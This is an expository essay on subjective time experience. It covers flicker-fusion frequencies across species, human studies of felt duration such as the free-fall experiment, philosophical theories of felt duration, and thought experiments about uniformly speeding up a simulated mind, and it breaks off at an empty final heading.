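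Regan, Murray and Silver (1977), in *Effect of body temperature on visual evoked potential delay and visual perception*, describe a patient with multiple sclerosis who, when warmed, saw less sharply but got better at telling two flashes from one. The researchers attribute this to the particular pattern of nerve damage. A change in how damaged nerves carry signals can therefore shorten the gap needed to tell two flashes apart without improving or speeding up the rest of vision.

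Cold-blooded animals would allow tests over a much wider range of temperatures, because their whole bodies warm and cool with their surroundings. In *Temperature-robust rapid eye movement and slow wave sleep in the lizard*, the lizards kept their usual sleep rhythms at different temperatures, and their brain activity shifted towards higher frequencies when they were warmer. Experimenters could train such an animal to distinguish a flickering light from a steady one and test whether its flicker-fusion frequency rises in proportion to the speed of its brain activity.

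## Comparisons between species

Warming or cooling a nervous system changes its speed only modestly. Species differ much more, and some animals combine what they see or hear over far shorter or longer times than people do. If those animals are conscious, their integration windows are evidence about what consciousness requires. Some researchers go further and infer that time seems to pass more slowly for animals with faster senses.

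### Von Baer's fast and slow humans

In a lecture published in 1864, the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer argued that people ultimately measure time against their own inner lives, and that the basic unit is the time they need to become aware of a sensation. He estimated this at between a tenth and a sixth of a second, which gives a person 6 to 10 "moments of life" each second. He thought that animals with a faster pulse perceived faster. A rabbit's heart beats about twice as fast as a person's and an ox's about half as fast, so a rabbit would experience considerably more in an hour than an ox.

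Von Baer then imagined people whose pulse, perception and lives ran a thousand times faster, while the rest of nature stayed the same. They would grow old in 29 days, and could easily follow a musket ball in flight. Someone born at the new moon would see the moon grow, shrink and vanish, and might conclude that all later nights would be dark. If life ran a million times faster, it would last about 40 minutes. A philosopher born on a summer evening would watch the sun sink and predict the end of the world. Flowers would never seem to change, and people would have to infer that animals move, just as we infer that the stars move.

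He also imagined slower lives. To people living a thousand times more slowly, a year would seem to last less than nine hours, and they would see plants grow. At a millionth of normal speed, a person would have only 189 perceptions a year. The sun would look like a glowing arc across the sky, just as a burning coal swung in a circle looks like a ring of fire.

Von Baer wanted to show that nature seems permanent only because human lives are short and fast. His examples describe a faster or slower brain in an unchanged world, and much of what he says about them follows from the rescaling argument. But he stipulated that the fast people would lose nothing of their inner lives, so the lecture illustrates the relative-timescale view without giving evidence for it.

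### Uexküll's moments

Jakob von Uexküll, a biologist who held that each species lives in its own perceptual world, credited von Baer with the idea and reported attempts to measure the unit in animals. *Time-plans of the organisms* explains that his "moment" was the length of time within which an animal cannot notice movement. He put the human moment at an eighteenth of a second, or about 56 milliseconds, for every sense. This is close to Brecher's figures for touch and vision, but people can hear two clicks only 10 to 20 milliseconds apart as separate.

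In an experiment Uexküll described, researchers clamped a snail's shell above a rubber ball floating on water, so that the snail could crawl without going anywhere. When they struck the snail with a small stick one to three times a second, it turned away. At four or more times a second, it began to crawl onto the stick, apparently treating it as a steady surface. Uexküll inferred that a snail has three or four moments a second, and that everything therefore seems to move faster to a snail than to a person. The experiment suggests that the snail combines touches over about a quarter of a second, but it doesn't show how fast anything seems to the snail to move.

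Another researcher trained fish to take food in front of a grey disc, and gave them a light blow if they approached when the disc had black and white sectors. When the disc spun fast enough for more than about 50 sectors to pass each second, the fish treated it as grey. Uexküll concluded that these fish, which hunt fast prey, see the world in slow motion. But he was comparing them with a human figure of 18 a second, which came from different tasks. People can see a bright light flicker at up to about 60 flashes a second, so the disc experiment is not evidence that the fish see faster than people.

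### Flicker fusion from snails to flies

Modern comparisons mostly use the flicker-fusion frequency. Researchers measure it either by training animals to tell a flickering light from a steady one or by recording the retina's electrical response to flicker.

Some of the best evidence comes from small birds. In *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds*, researchers trained blue tits and two species of flycatcher to choose between flickering and steady lamps. The best pied flycatcher could tell them apart at up to 146 flashes a second, and the average for eight birds was 138. Mogensen cites values of 200 to 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. The table adds a salamander and a dog from *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* (Healy, McNally and colleagues, 2013).

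| Animal | Flicker-fusion frequency | Length of one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Giant African snail | 0.57 Hz | About 1,750 ms |
| Tiger salamander | 30 Hz | 33 ms |
| Human, in bright light | About 60 Hz | 17 ms |
| Dog | 80 Hz | 13 ms |
| Budgerigar | 77–93 Hz | 11–13 ms |
| Pied flycatcher | Up to 146 Hz | 7 ms |
| Honeybees, dragonflies and flies | 200–350 Hz | 3–5 ms |

The snail's value is the lowest in *A flashing light may not be that flashy*, a systematic review. The highest, 300 to 500 hertz, belongs to a beetle, but it came from a pit organ rather than an eye, and the researchers who measured it acknowledged that it was inaccurate.

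### Size, metabolism and light

Healy and colleagues expected small animals with fast metabolisms to have faster vision. Such animals can turn and react quickly enough to use the extra detail, whereas a large animal would spend energy on information that arrived too fast for its body to act on. They collected data on 34 vertebrate species and fitted a statistical model that allowed for how closely the species were related:

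F = c + 13.24 log₁₀ q − 0.0002m − 41.1L

Here F is the flicker-fusion frequency in hertz, c is a constant, q is the resting metabolic rate per gram and m is body mass in grams. L is 1 for species that live in dim light and 0 for the others. A tenfold higher metabolic rate raises F by about 13 hertz, and an extra 10 kilograms of body mass lowers it by 2.

Living in dim light lowers flicker-fusion frequency by 41 hertz, about as much as a thousandfold drop in metabolic rate does. For example, the goldfish and the tiger salamander in the sample both weigh about 11 grams and have similar metabolic rates. The goldfish, which the researchers classed as living in bright light, has a flicker-fusion frequency of 67 hertz, more than twice the salamander's. Eyes that work in dim light have to collect light for longer, which blurs rapid changes.

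Later work supports the link with an animal's way of life more clearly than the link with size. *The flicker fusion frequency of budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus) revisited* reports that although budgerigars are small, agile and live in bright deserts, their vision is no faster than a chicken's. The University of Galway's *Fast-paced lives demand faster vision* describes a 2026 study of 237 species by Clinton Haarlem, Kevin Healy and others. Flying species had roughly twice the flicker-fusion frequency of other animals, and predators that chase fast prey had higher values than animals whose food moves slowly or not at all. The university reports an effect of size only for aquatic species.

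Flicker-fusion frequency also depends on how fast the tissue responds, and warmer tissue responds faster. Healy and colleagues note that swordfish raise their flicker-fusion frequency by warming their eyes, and blowflies by warming parts of their heads. Researchers comparing animals therefore need to know how warm each one was, and also how bright the light was. The review *Temporal vision* finds that many studies document temperature and brightness poorly.

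### Auditory windows in humans and macaques

Faster vision does not imply that all of an animal's windows are shorter, so researchers have also compared hearing. In *Evolutionary Elongation of the Time Window of Integration in Auditory Cortex*, Itoh, Nejime and colleagues (2019) played tones of 2 to 100 milliseconds to 12 people and four macaques, and 200-millisecond tones to the people only. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the series of electrical waves that each tone produced. If a stage of processing adds up sound over 50 milliseconds, a 2-millisecond tone should produce a smaller wave at that stage than a longer tone.

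In both people and macaques, the first wave was as strong for 2-millisecond tones as for longer ones. In people, the second wave came after roughly 100 milliseconds, got smaller as the tones got shorter, and was absent for tones of 5 milliseconds or less. In macaques, it came after 55 milliseconds and did not clearly change with tone length. The fourth wave was clear in people only when the tone lasted 200 milliseconds, but part of it appeared in macaques even with 2-millisecond tones. Itoh and colleagues concluded that humans have longer windows than macaques at the later stages of processing in the auditory cortex.

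The conclusion depends on which waves correspond. If one matches them by timing instead of order, the human second wave corresponds to the macaque fourth wave, which came after about 95 milliseconds. Part of that wave also needed a long tone, so the two species would have similar windows, as the researchers acknowledge.

The macaque waves came about twice as early as the human ones, so macaque hearing may be much like human hearing at double speed. If so, the macaques' second wave should also have disappeared for the shortest tones. It did not measurably shrink, but it was so small even for the longest tones that a study of four animals could hardly have detected a decrease.

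In *Evidence for evolutionary divergence in temporal integration windows*, Dheerendra, Petkov and colleagues (2026) reviewed brain scans and neural recordings from humans, macaques and marmosets. They also conclude that macaques favour shorter windows, but place the difference in the primary auditory cortex rather than at later stages. In the recordings from patients and ferrets, the ferrets' windows were also shorter, although the difference in electrodes could have affected the result.

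Dheerendra and colleagues suggest that human hearing may have evolved longer integration windows to process speech. If so, the difference comes from a change in one system and is not evidence that the human brain as a whole runs more slowly than a macaque's.

### Three-second movements in mammals

In the 1990s, Gerstner and colleagues timed units of movement in mammals of very different sizes. They reported that the units lasted about 3 seconds on average, as in Pöppel's evidence from people, and proposed that mammals share this duration. That would be surprising, because small mammals breathe, step and chew faster than large ones. It might point to a timer independent of the body's pace.

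As with the human actions, the result depends on where the observer marks the end of one movement and the start of the next. Even if a duration is constant across species, it need not come from a shared timer. Biologists have found that the top speed of running and swimming organisms is roughly proportional to their length, so organisms from bacteria to large vertebrates take around a tenth of a second to move one body length, give or take a factor of ten. Bacteria have no nervous system, so this regularity cannot depend on how brains keep time. The relative-timescale view is also compatible with mammals sharing some durations, because they have similar neurons at similar temperatures.

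### From faster senses to more experience

Schukraft (2020), in *The Subjective Experience of Time*, argues that the rate of subjective experience may differ between species. An animal with a faster rate would have more subjective moments per second and perceive the world roughly as if it were slowed down, so a minute of pain might contain more suffering for a bird than for a person. Schukraft put the chance that species differ in this way, to a degree that matters morally, at about 70 per cent, based on people's reports of altered time and on differences between animals in behaviour, neurology and temporal resolution.

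Rethink Priorities' *Research summary* suggests that a zebra finch might normally experience time as a person does at the moment of a car crash. But the human case counts against using temporal resolution to measure how fast time seems to pass. Mogensen cites Stetson and colleagues (2007), who tested people's vision during a frightening free fall and found no improvement in temporal resolution. If time can seem to slow down without any gain in resolution, then high resolution is not what makes it seem slow.

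Temporal resolution can also change without time seeming to change. A person's flicker-fusion frequency is about four times lower in very dim light than in bright light, but events do not seem to happen four times as fast in the dark. People can also detect much shorter gaps between clicks than between flashes, yet time does not seem to slow down when they close their eyes. In a thesis, Haarlem found that flicker-fusion thresholds vary substantially between healthy people but stay stable within each person. This variation alone does not show that people with higher thresholds experience more in a day.

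Flicker fusion may largely reflect the eye. The Debrief's *Scientists Say ‘Timescapes’ Could Unlock the Mystery Behind Non-Human Perception of Time* reports that Ishan Singhal, Jonathan Birch and Anil Seth argue in *Timescapes of Non-Human Experience* (2026) that it measures the sensitivity of the retina and reveals little about how perception is organised in time. Their claim is too strong for the flycatchers, because a trained bird can choose the right lamp only if its brain uses information about the flicker. But the choice does not show how many moments of experience the bird has in a second.

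Singhal and colleagues propose measuring five timescales separately: how long an animal takes to combine inputs into one moment, how long it takes to revise a percept, how long it attends to one thing, how long a percept outlasts its stimulus, and how long a percept stays stable before it switches. A species could be fast on one of these and slow on another, in which case no single number would give its rate of experience.

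Behaviour provides better support for Schukraft's conclusion than flicker does. Mogensen describes assassin flies, whose nervous systems need 6 to 9 milliseconds to process an image and prepare a response. Human photoreceptors take 30 to 60 milliseconds just to start signalling to the brain. In the fly, a whole chain of processes runs faster, as it would in a uniform speed-up, but a fly's brain also differs from a human brain in almost every other way.

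Comparing how time feels to different species raises a further difficulty. Mogensen notes that an animal perceiving the world at its normal pace would presumably find time neither fast nor slow. Researchers would first need to know what variable changes in a person's mind when time seems slow, and then compare the usual level of that variable across species. According to theories descended from von Baer's, the variable is the number of perceptual frames per second, but flicker-fusion frequency does not measure this.

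### What the variation rules out

Differences between species count against one form of the absolute-timescale view. The shortest flicker cycle that humans can detect lasts 17 milliseconds, but pied flycatchers can detect one of 7 milliseconds. If flycatchers see consciously, visual experience does not require a window of at least 17 milliseconds. The shortest cycle a salamander can detect is almost five times as long as the flycatcher's, and the range is much wider if snails and insects are conscious too. If these animals are conscious, no single short window in milliseconds is necessary for consciousness.

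A supporter of the absolute-timescale view could instead require a window between, say, one millisecond and several seconds, which would include every animal in the table but might exclude a brain running a million times faster. Or they could apply the requirement to a slower process. People with a flicker limit of 17 milliseconds also have windows of several hundred milliseconds, and flycatchers may too. The Debrief reports that apparent motion, an illusion that people see at intervals between about 100 and 450 milliseconds, also occurs in other vertebrates and in invertebrates. Researchers could test whether animals with faster vision need shorter intervals to see it.

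## Theories of what felt duration is

Whether a minute feels longer to a flycatcher than to a person depends on what felt duration is. Philosophers have proposed at least four theories of it, but they have little direct evidence. Experimenters can only record what people say about time, and people can describe the same few seconds differently.

### Reports of how fast time passes

Psychologists can ask people how long something lasted or how fast time seemed to pass. If both answers reflected a single feeling, people who felt time passing slowly should also overestimate durations.

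Droit-Volet and Wearden (2016), in *Passage of Time Judgments Are Not Duration Judgments*, tested this in everyday life. They gave smartphones to 14 students and 13 people aged about 70. Eight times a day for five days, the phone prompted them to estimate the length of three sounds, to produce sounds of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds, and to rate how fast time was passing compared with the clock. People said time passed faster when they were happy and slower when they were sad, but these ratings had no detectable relation to how they estimated or produced the sounds.

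However, the ratings were about whatever the person was doing when the phone went off, while the estimates were about sounds of less than two seconds. Mogensen cites later work that did find a relation for durations longer than about half a minute.

In one half of the experiment in Bratzke's *Emotional pictures and time* (2026), 87 people judged how long pictures stayed on a screen, which was 2, 4 or 6 seconds. In the other half, they judged how fast time passed while they looked. Time seemed to pass faster with pictures that people found more arousing or more pleasant, but neither quality significantly affected judged duration. Earlier experiments found that emotion affects judged duration, and Bratzke left out the most extreme pictures, so this contrast may be weaker for stronger emotions.

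The two kinds of answer are related. In *Do “auditory” and “visual” time really feel the same?* (Bratzke, 2025), 67 people judged tones and blue squares lasting from 0.2 to 5 seconds. When people judged a stimulus of a given length to be longer, they also tended to say time had passed more slowly, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.59. *Cognitive effects on experienced duration and speed of time* reports a similar link, although the difficulty of a memory task affected the two answers differently. But in *Mindfulness meditation, time judgment and time experience*, people always said time passed faster with a meditation exercise, even though the exercise shortened their duration estimates on one timescale and lengthened them on another.

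Reports of speed and estimates of duration therefore seem to have partly different sources. But a report of speed is also a judgement and may not describe a feeling. Wearden and colleagues argued in 2014 that people often say time flew only because they see from a clock that it is later than they thought. Mogensen notes in *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* that some psychologists doubt experiments can separate felt from judged duration at all.

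### Reading numbers in free fall

People who survive accidents often say that time slowed down. Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007), in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, tested whether people's vision also has finer time resolution at such moments, like a high-speed camera's.

The experimenters built a display, worn like a wristwatch, that alternated a two-digit number with its negative image. People can read the number when the alternation is slow, but when it is fast the two images blend into a uniform field. The experimenters found the limit for each of 20 people by shortening the period of alternation in steps of 6 milliseconds. The average limit was about 47 milliseconds by day and 33 at night. They then set the display to a period 6 milliseconds shorter than each person's limit and dropped the person backwards from a tower into a net. The fall covered 31 metres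 and took 2.49 seconds.

Seven participants also estimated the length of the fall with a stopwatch. After watching someone else drop, they imagined falling themselves and gave an average of 2.17 seconds. After their own fall, they replayed it in memory and gave an average of 2.96 seconds, 36 per cent longer.

If their vision had sped up by 36 per cent too, the daytime limit would have fallen from 47 to about 35 milliseconds. A display with a period of 41 milliseconds would have been readable, and Stetson and colleagues calculated that participants should have got about 79 per cent of the digits right. The participants did much worse, and no better than people who did the task on the ground.

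Stetson and colleagues concluded that time does not slow down during the fall. They suggested that fear makes the brain store richer memories, which make the event seem longer afterwards.

The experiment is good evidence that frightened people do not see in slow motion, but weaker evidence about how long the fall felt, because the stopwatch estimates came from imagination and memory. Some of the 36 per cent arose because people imagined the fall as 13 per cent shorter than it was. Their estimates afterwards were only 19 per cent too long. A fall could also feel long without any improvement in vision, depending on what felt duration is.

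### An intrinsic measure of experience

Dainton holds that a stretch of experience has its own felt length, which he measures in seconds*. A person can misjudge this length. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he adds that many animals may be unable to make any judgement about their experiences, but those experiences could still have a felt length. He also considers a world of minds with nothing physical in it, like the one the idealist philosopher Berkeley described, which would contain seconds* but no ordinary seconds.

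There is no standard unit for seconds*. People use clock units instead, which is usually good enough because felt duration and clock duration rarely differ much.

Lee (2013), in the draft paper *Subjective Duration*, argues against an intrinsic measure but gives a case that makes it attractive. Two individuals, Quickly and Slowly, normally experience events at different rates. A one-second tone feels to Slowly the way a two-second tone feels to Quickly. The same holds for everything else they perceive, so the world seems to Quickly as it would seem to Slowly if everything happened twice as fast. Neither need be mistaken. The difference is easy to describe with an intrinsic measure, because each second contains twice as many seconds* for Slowly as for Quickly.

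Such a measure would also explain a common preference about pain. Lee thinks most people would choose an hour of pain with their brain running at normal speed over an hour of equally intense pain with every process in their brain running twice as fast, because the fast hour would feel like two.

His objection comes from illusions in which a single event seems to last longer than it does. In an experiment on the oddball effect, Tse and colleagues (2004) showed people a series of identical black circles interrupted by a red one. The black circles lasted 1,050 milliseconds each, and the red circle seemed just as long when it lasted only 800.

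If the whole stream of consciousness had one measure of length, stretching the stream should affect everything the person was experiencing at the time, just as slowing a film slows both the picture and the soundtrack. Lee cites evidence from Pariyadath and Eagleman (2007) that this does not happen. When an unexpected sound seemed longer than it was, a light flickering at the same moment did not seem to flicker more slowly.

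A supporter of the intrinsic measure could say that each sense has its own measure. Lee replies that the supporter would then have to say how many independent measures a stream of consciousness contains. The supporter could also say that the oddball effect may change only how long people judge the circle to last, in which case it would not be evidence about felt length. This reply fits Dainton's distinction between felt and judged duration, but it makes seconds* even harder to measure, since any conflicting result could be attributed to judgement.

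### Duration compared with thought

*Perceiving the Passing of Time* (Phillips 2013) begins with a rock climber whose one-second fall seems to take ten seconds. Phillips wants to keep the natural idea that an experience lasts as long as the event it presents seems to last. But this idea implies that if the climber perceived the fall as lasting ten seconds, her experience would continue for nine seconds after she hit the ground.

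Phillips avoids this by denying that people perceive absolute durations. They perceive only how long events last relative to one another, and a conscious person can always compare events with their own thinking, imagining and remembering. Thought speeds up in an accident, so the climber perceives her fall as lasting as long as a great many thoughts, which it did, and her experience can end when the fall does.

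The psychiatrists Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti interviewed people who had believed they were about to die. Of these, 78 per cent said that time had seemed to pass differently, almost always more slowly, and 68 per cent said that their thoughts had sped up. Phillips thinks that if people had perceived the world as slowed down in absolute terms, their thoughts should have seemed to run at the usual speed.

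A driver who usually has three thoughts a second might have nine while her car skids for one second. She could judge by her thoughts and say the skid took three seconds, or judge by how cars normally move and say it took one second while her mind raced. On Phillips's account, both reports describe the same ratio between thoughts and events.

Valtteri Arstila proposed a similar explanation in 2012. He thinks people notice the speed-up indirectly, through how quickly they can shift attention, act and react. Arstila and Phillips both favour the idea that the brain processes information faster in danger. In *Slow time perception can be learned*, Buckley (2014) contrasts this idea with two others, that the senses record more and that memory stores more.

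On this view, the free-fall result is unsurprising, because thought can speed up while vision stays the same. Phillips objects that Stetson and colleagues assumed that felt duration depends on the sharpness of the senses. He also thinks his account better explains why slowed time would be useful. Seeing a charging tiger as slower gives its prey no more time to escape, but thinking faster lets the prey choose an escape route sooner.

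Phillips wants to extend the account to less dramatic cases. Fever, stimulant drugs and trains of rapid clicks make people overestimate durations, and psychologists usually explain this with an internal clock that ticks faster. Phillips suggests that faster mental activity might explain it instead. In 2011, Jones and colleagues found that clicks also made people quicker at arithmetic. The men in the hot tub are harder for him to explain because they showed no systematic sign of gathering evidence faster, although their task may not have involved the kind of conscious thought he has in mind.

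Lee pointed out in earlier work that the oddball effect raises a further difficulty. If a circle shown for 800 milliseconds produces an experience lasting 1,050 milliseconds, later experiences must start 250 milliseconds late. After four such circles, the viewer's experience would be a second behind the world. Phillips answers that experiences of the black circles may get shorter as the brain becomes used to them, and that the experience of the red circle may not be stretched at all.

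The main objection is that it is unclear what units mental activity should be measured in. Counting thoughts works only if one can say where a thought ends, and a memory, a mental image and a step in an argument may have no common measure. Mogensen compares the problem to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. Human minds may be similar enough to compare roughly with one another, but comparing them with the mind of a bird or an insect is harder. Phillips himself warns that scores on mental tests are a poor measure of mental activity, because a panicking person's thoughts can race while their performance drops.

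Lee adds that a mind could be full of thoughts and have no sense of duration. The amount of thinking can affect how long an event seems only if something keeps track of that amount.

### Counting quanta of experience

The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme proposed in 2014 that experience comes in discrete quanta, each of which is one specious present. According to Mogensen, the theory holds that whatever a quantum presents seems to take one unit of subjective time. The felt duration of a longer event is the number of quanta in the experience of it. If someone has ten quanta a second, their experience of a three-second skid contains 30. If the rate rises to 15 a second, it contains 45, and the skid feels 50% longer. The theory resembles von Baer's older idea of "moments of life".

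Merino-Rajme thinks people have a rough impression of how many quanta go by. But experience does not seem to come in pieces, so it is hard to see what they would be counting. Mogensen suggests that the number of quanta could determine felt duration without anyone noticing them. A person might detect a faster rate because details that normally blur together become visible.

The people in free fall saw no such extra detail. Mogensen therefore thinks slowed time in emergencies needs a different explanation, perhaps the one Arstila and Phillips give. Quanta could still matter where temporal resolution differs, as it does between species.

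The philosopher Michael Lockwood had suggested a related idea, that in an emergency the specious present covers less clock time but feels just as long. If it shrinks from one second to half a second, a car moving at 10 metres a second covers 5 metres within a single present instead of 10, so it seems to move half as fast. This proposal does not require experience to be discrete, because overlapping presents in a continuous series could shrink too.

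The quantum theory requires experience to be discrete. Experiments on discrete perception support this only weakly, since even researchers who accept discrete updates disagree about their rate. If experience is continuous, it is unclear how many experiences a given period contains. Mogensen considers three options for a minute of continuous pain: no experiences, infinitely many, or exactly one. If the answer is one, then measuring pain by counting experiences makes eight hours of unbroken pain no worse than one second of it.

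### What closing the gaps could add

Mogensen also asks why an hour of pain should be worse if it contains more quanta. He finds a general reason only by supposing that consciousness switches off between percepts. A faster rate would then pack the percepts more closely and fill more of the hour with pain.

Suppose each percept lasts x milliseconds and is followed by a gap of y milliseconds. The share of time filled with experience is

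x/(x + y)

The share can never exceed 1, which it reaches when the gaps have closed completely. Closing them therefore multiplies the time filled with experience by at most

(x + y)/x = 1 + y/x

If percepts and the gaps between them both last 50 milliseconds, there are ten percepts a second and they fill half of it. At twenty a second, percepts of the same length fill the whole second, which doubles the amount of experience. Filling the gaps could increase experience a millionfold only if percepts took up just a millionth of ordinary waking life, or about one second in every eleven and a half days.

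The calculation rests on two conjectures: that there are gaps at all, and that percepts keep their length in milliseconds while the gaps shrink. In a uniform speed-up by a factor k, both would shrink, and the share of time filled with experience would be

(x/k)/(x/k + y/k) = x/(x + y)

which is the same as before. The bound is thus a limit on what closing gaps can achieve, not a prediction about a uniformly faster brain. Mogensen himself points out that on this account, a pain is worse because it fills more clock time. Felt duration does no work of its own.

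### Momentary experiences and later impressions

Lee accepts that Quickly and Slowly could differ, but he does not think they would differ in how much felt time their experiences contain. He believes that the stream of consciousness consists of "atoms", which are experiences that have no shorter experiences as parts. An atom can still present a whole stretch of change, as in the retentional model. Atoms can take some time to occur and can overlap, so Lee's view does not depend on discrete frames.

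Lee bases this on how the brain must detect change. It receives signals one after another, and has to compare them and produce a result that represents the earlier and later stages together. He thinks experience depends on this result, not on the succession of signals that led to it.

When Quickly and Slowly hear a half-second tone, each may have an atom that presents the tone, and the tone may seem longer to one than to the other. But five minutes of pain will not fit into one atom. According to Lee, such a pain has no felt length in itself. The sufferer only has impressions, at particular moments, of how long it has lasted, and these may differ between Quickly and Slowly.

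One might try to explain felt duration as the amount of information that passes through consciousness. Tse and colleagues suggested that an oddball seems longer because people attend more to it and so take in more information about it. Lee replies that this could be true even if felt duration is not an amount of information. The brain may use the flow of information as a clock, just as someone might estimate the length of a journey from how much petrol the car has used, although the length itself is not an amount of petrol.

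Lee supports the distinction with two imaginary creatures. One takes in plenty of information but has no mechanism for tracking time, so it doesn't experience duration. The other perceives duration with a dedicated clock that is unaffected by how much information comes in. If both are possible, the flow of information is neither sufficient nor necessary for experiencing duration. An opponent could reply that the first creature's experience would still have a felt length, since Dainton allows for felt duration without any ability to judge it.

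Lee also appeals to everyday experience. Time does not seem to pass more slowly in hearing than in vision, despite hearing's finer resolution. In Bratzke's experiment with tones and squares, however, people did say that time passed more slowly with the tones. The difference was only about 6 per cent of the length of the rating scale, which is small beside the difference in resolution. The experiment does not affect Lee's other examples, such as the fact that time does not speed up when someone takes off their glasses, although they see less detail.

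His reading of the free fall is close to that of Stetson and colleagues, since both mainly emphasize how long the fall seems in retrospect. But like Phillips, he doubts that slower time would necessarily sharpen vision, so he does not think the digit-reading results settle whether experience changed during the fall.

Lee's view has an implication about pain that most people would find incredible. Suppose a person has a constant pain for 5 minutes on one occasion and for 15 minutes on another. Each moment of the shorter pain can be paired with a moment three times as far into the longer one, and the pain feels the same at both. If clock time makes no difference to what an experience is like, and an experience is nothing more than its moments, then the longer pain as a whole feels no different from the shorter one.

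Later impressions don't seem able to account for the difference between a short and a long pain either. A doctor's promise to make a patient remember an hour of agony as brief would hardly make the hour more acceptable. The impression might also change from one day to the next, or the patient might have none. Lee admits all this and accepts the consequences. He argues that introspection doesn't contradict his view, and that the intrinsic difference between a short and a long pain is a theory people have taken for granted.

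### What each theory implies about clock time

Dainton's view does not settle how a uniform speed-up would feel. If seconds* are distinct from seconds, something must determine how many seconds* a fast brain's afternoon contains. If the sequence of brain states determines this, the afternoon would feel as long as ever. If clock time does, an afternoon lived a thousand times faster would feel a thousand times shorter. An intrinsic measure is compatible with either possibility, so it allows the absolute-timescale view but does not support it.

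The philosopher Christopher Peacocke describes a copy of Earth on which everything happens twice as fast. He argues that a man on Earth and his fast counterpart would experience duration differently. Phillips holds that they would experience it in exactly the same way, because every event would take up the same amount of thought. Phillips's theory also implies that the world would seem slow if only the brain sped up.

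On the quantum theory, how long an afternoon would feel to a faster brain depends on what sets the length of a quantum. At ten quanta a second, a four-hour afternoon contains 144,000. If neural processes set the rate, a brain running a thousand times faster would fit the same number into 14.4 seconds, and the afternoon would feel just as long. But if no quantum could be shorter than 50 milliseconds, those 14.4 seconds would contain at most 288. Merino-Rajme's theory does not need such a minimum, and there could be one only if the length of a quantum depended on something other than the brain's speed.

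Lee holds that a long experience has no intrinsic felt duration, so there is none for clock time to determine. If the same brain states bring the same momentary experiences, the fast brain would also have the same impressions of how long its afternoon had lasted.

These theories are about how long experience feels, and they mostly assume that there is experience. Lee comes closest to the other version of the absolute-timescale view when he says that the stages of the process behind an atom may be too short-lived to produce any experience on their own. He does not say whether they are too short in milliseconds or only too small a part of the process.

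## Thought experiments about running one mind at different speeds

Philosophers imagine changing the speed of a whole mind while keeping everything else in proportion, which no experiment has done. They often imagine a digital copy of a brain, because a computer can run the same program quickly or slowly.

Mogensen imagines a woman called Simone. From her birth, tiny probes throughout her nervous system record everything her neurons do, down to the molecular level. After her death, people use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times, with the computer's clock set to a different speed each time. One simulation takes decades and another less than an hour. Fitting an 80-year life into an hour would mean running it about 700,000 times faster.

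Mogensen assumes for the sake of argument that a simulation can be conscious and that each one produces a new person with the same experiences as Simone. He then asks whether the pains and pleasures of the hour-long life matter as much as hers did. This question about the value of experiences is separate from whether the hour-long life would contain the same experiences at all. People who think it would can appeal to how a mind is organised.

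### The argument from organisation

The argument for the relative-timescale view has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a system has experience, and what that experience is like, depends only on the system's functional organisation.
2. A uniform speed-up leaves the functional organisation unchanged.
3. So a uniform speed-up leaves the experience unchanged.

*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) uses "functional organisation" to cover both how a whole system turns inputs into outputs and how it works internally, including which states cause which others.

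The conclusion follows only if "organisation" means the same thing in both premises. If it covers only which states cause which others, and in what order, then a speed-up preserves it. But so does pausing Simone's simulation for a year in the middle of a sneeze, and it is far from obvious that experience depends only on causal order. If organisation also includes rates in seconds, it is easier to believe that experience depends only on organisation, but a speed-up changes it.

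The relative-timescale view needs a definition of organisation between these, one that includes the proportions between durations. Brains seem to depend on at least these proportions. A neuron might fire only if two signals reach it within 5 milliseconds of each other, so the order of the signals does not settle whether it fires. In a brain running a thousand times faster, the limit would be 0.005 milliseconds, but the signals would also arrive a thousand times closer together, so the same neurons would fire. Theories of consciousness differ on whether absolute durations matter too. They would matter in a theory that tied experience to how fast ion channels open and close. Integrated information theory instead uses the time grain at which a system has the most causal power over itself, and that grain would shrink in a uniform speed-up.

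*The Place of Time in Cognition* (Weiskopf, 2004) explains the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's reason for leaving seconds out of descriptions of mental processes. Each particular act of dividing 256 by 16 happens in some place and takes some amount of time. But division as a *type* of mental process has no duration of its own, because brains and silicon chips can both do it and chips are faster. Pylyshyn thought this would hold even if everything that could divide 256 by 16 took equally long, because the duration would still belong to the material doing the division.

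This is more convincing for arithmetic than for experience. Two systems have both divided 256 by 16 if they reach 16 by the right steps, but there is no similar test of whether two systems feel the same pain. Pylyshyn also assumes that minds made of very different materials can have the same mental states. Weiskopf thinks we should judge this assumption by whether the same explanations work for all such minds. Nobody yet has explanations of experience good enough to check this.

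### Speeding up by small steps

Imagining a gradual change gives a stronger argument that consciousness does not depend on how many seconds its processes take. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon parts that respond in exactly the same way, so the person's behaviour never changes. If experience faded along the way, the person would go on describing vivid experiences while losing them, which is hard to believe.

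The same reasoning applies to speed, except that the speed would have to rise everywhere at once, because one fast neuron would disturb its neighbours. If a brain and everything it interacts with sped up by 0.1 per cent at a time, they would run a thousand times faster after about 6,900 steps. If the person had no experience by then, their experience must either have vanished at a single 0.1 per cent step or have faded while they continued to call it vivid.

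The philosopher Ned Block objects that Chalmers's argument begs the question. If experience depends on the material a brain is made of, replacing neurons would change the experience, whatever the person said. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* adds that a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change. Someone who thinks that experience requires a minimum duration can answer the speed version in the same way. They then have to accept that people could be completely wrong about whether they are having vivid experiences, which is a serious problem for their view but not a contradiction.

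*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a draft paper that replies to Mogensen, bases its argument on a conversation instead. Suppose a warlock's spell slows down everything in someone's brain by a factor of ten, so that a ten-minute conversation takes 100 minutes. If her experience did not slow down too, she would finish experiencing the conversation after ten minutes, with 90 minutes of it still to come. The draft calls this being "jet lagged" and considers it absurd. It also points out that physical limits such as the speed of light might prevent minds from running much faster than ours, but would not prevent them from running slower.

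The argument is good evidence that experience keeps pace with the brain processes behind it, but it does not establish that the slowed conversation feels ten minutes long. A supporter of the absolute-timescale view can say that the experience lasts 100 minutes and feels that long, or that it disappears because everything happens too slowly.

### Computation without elapsed time

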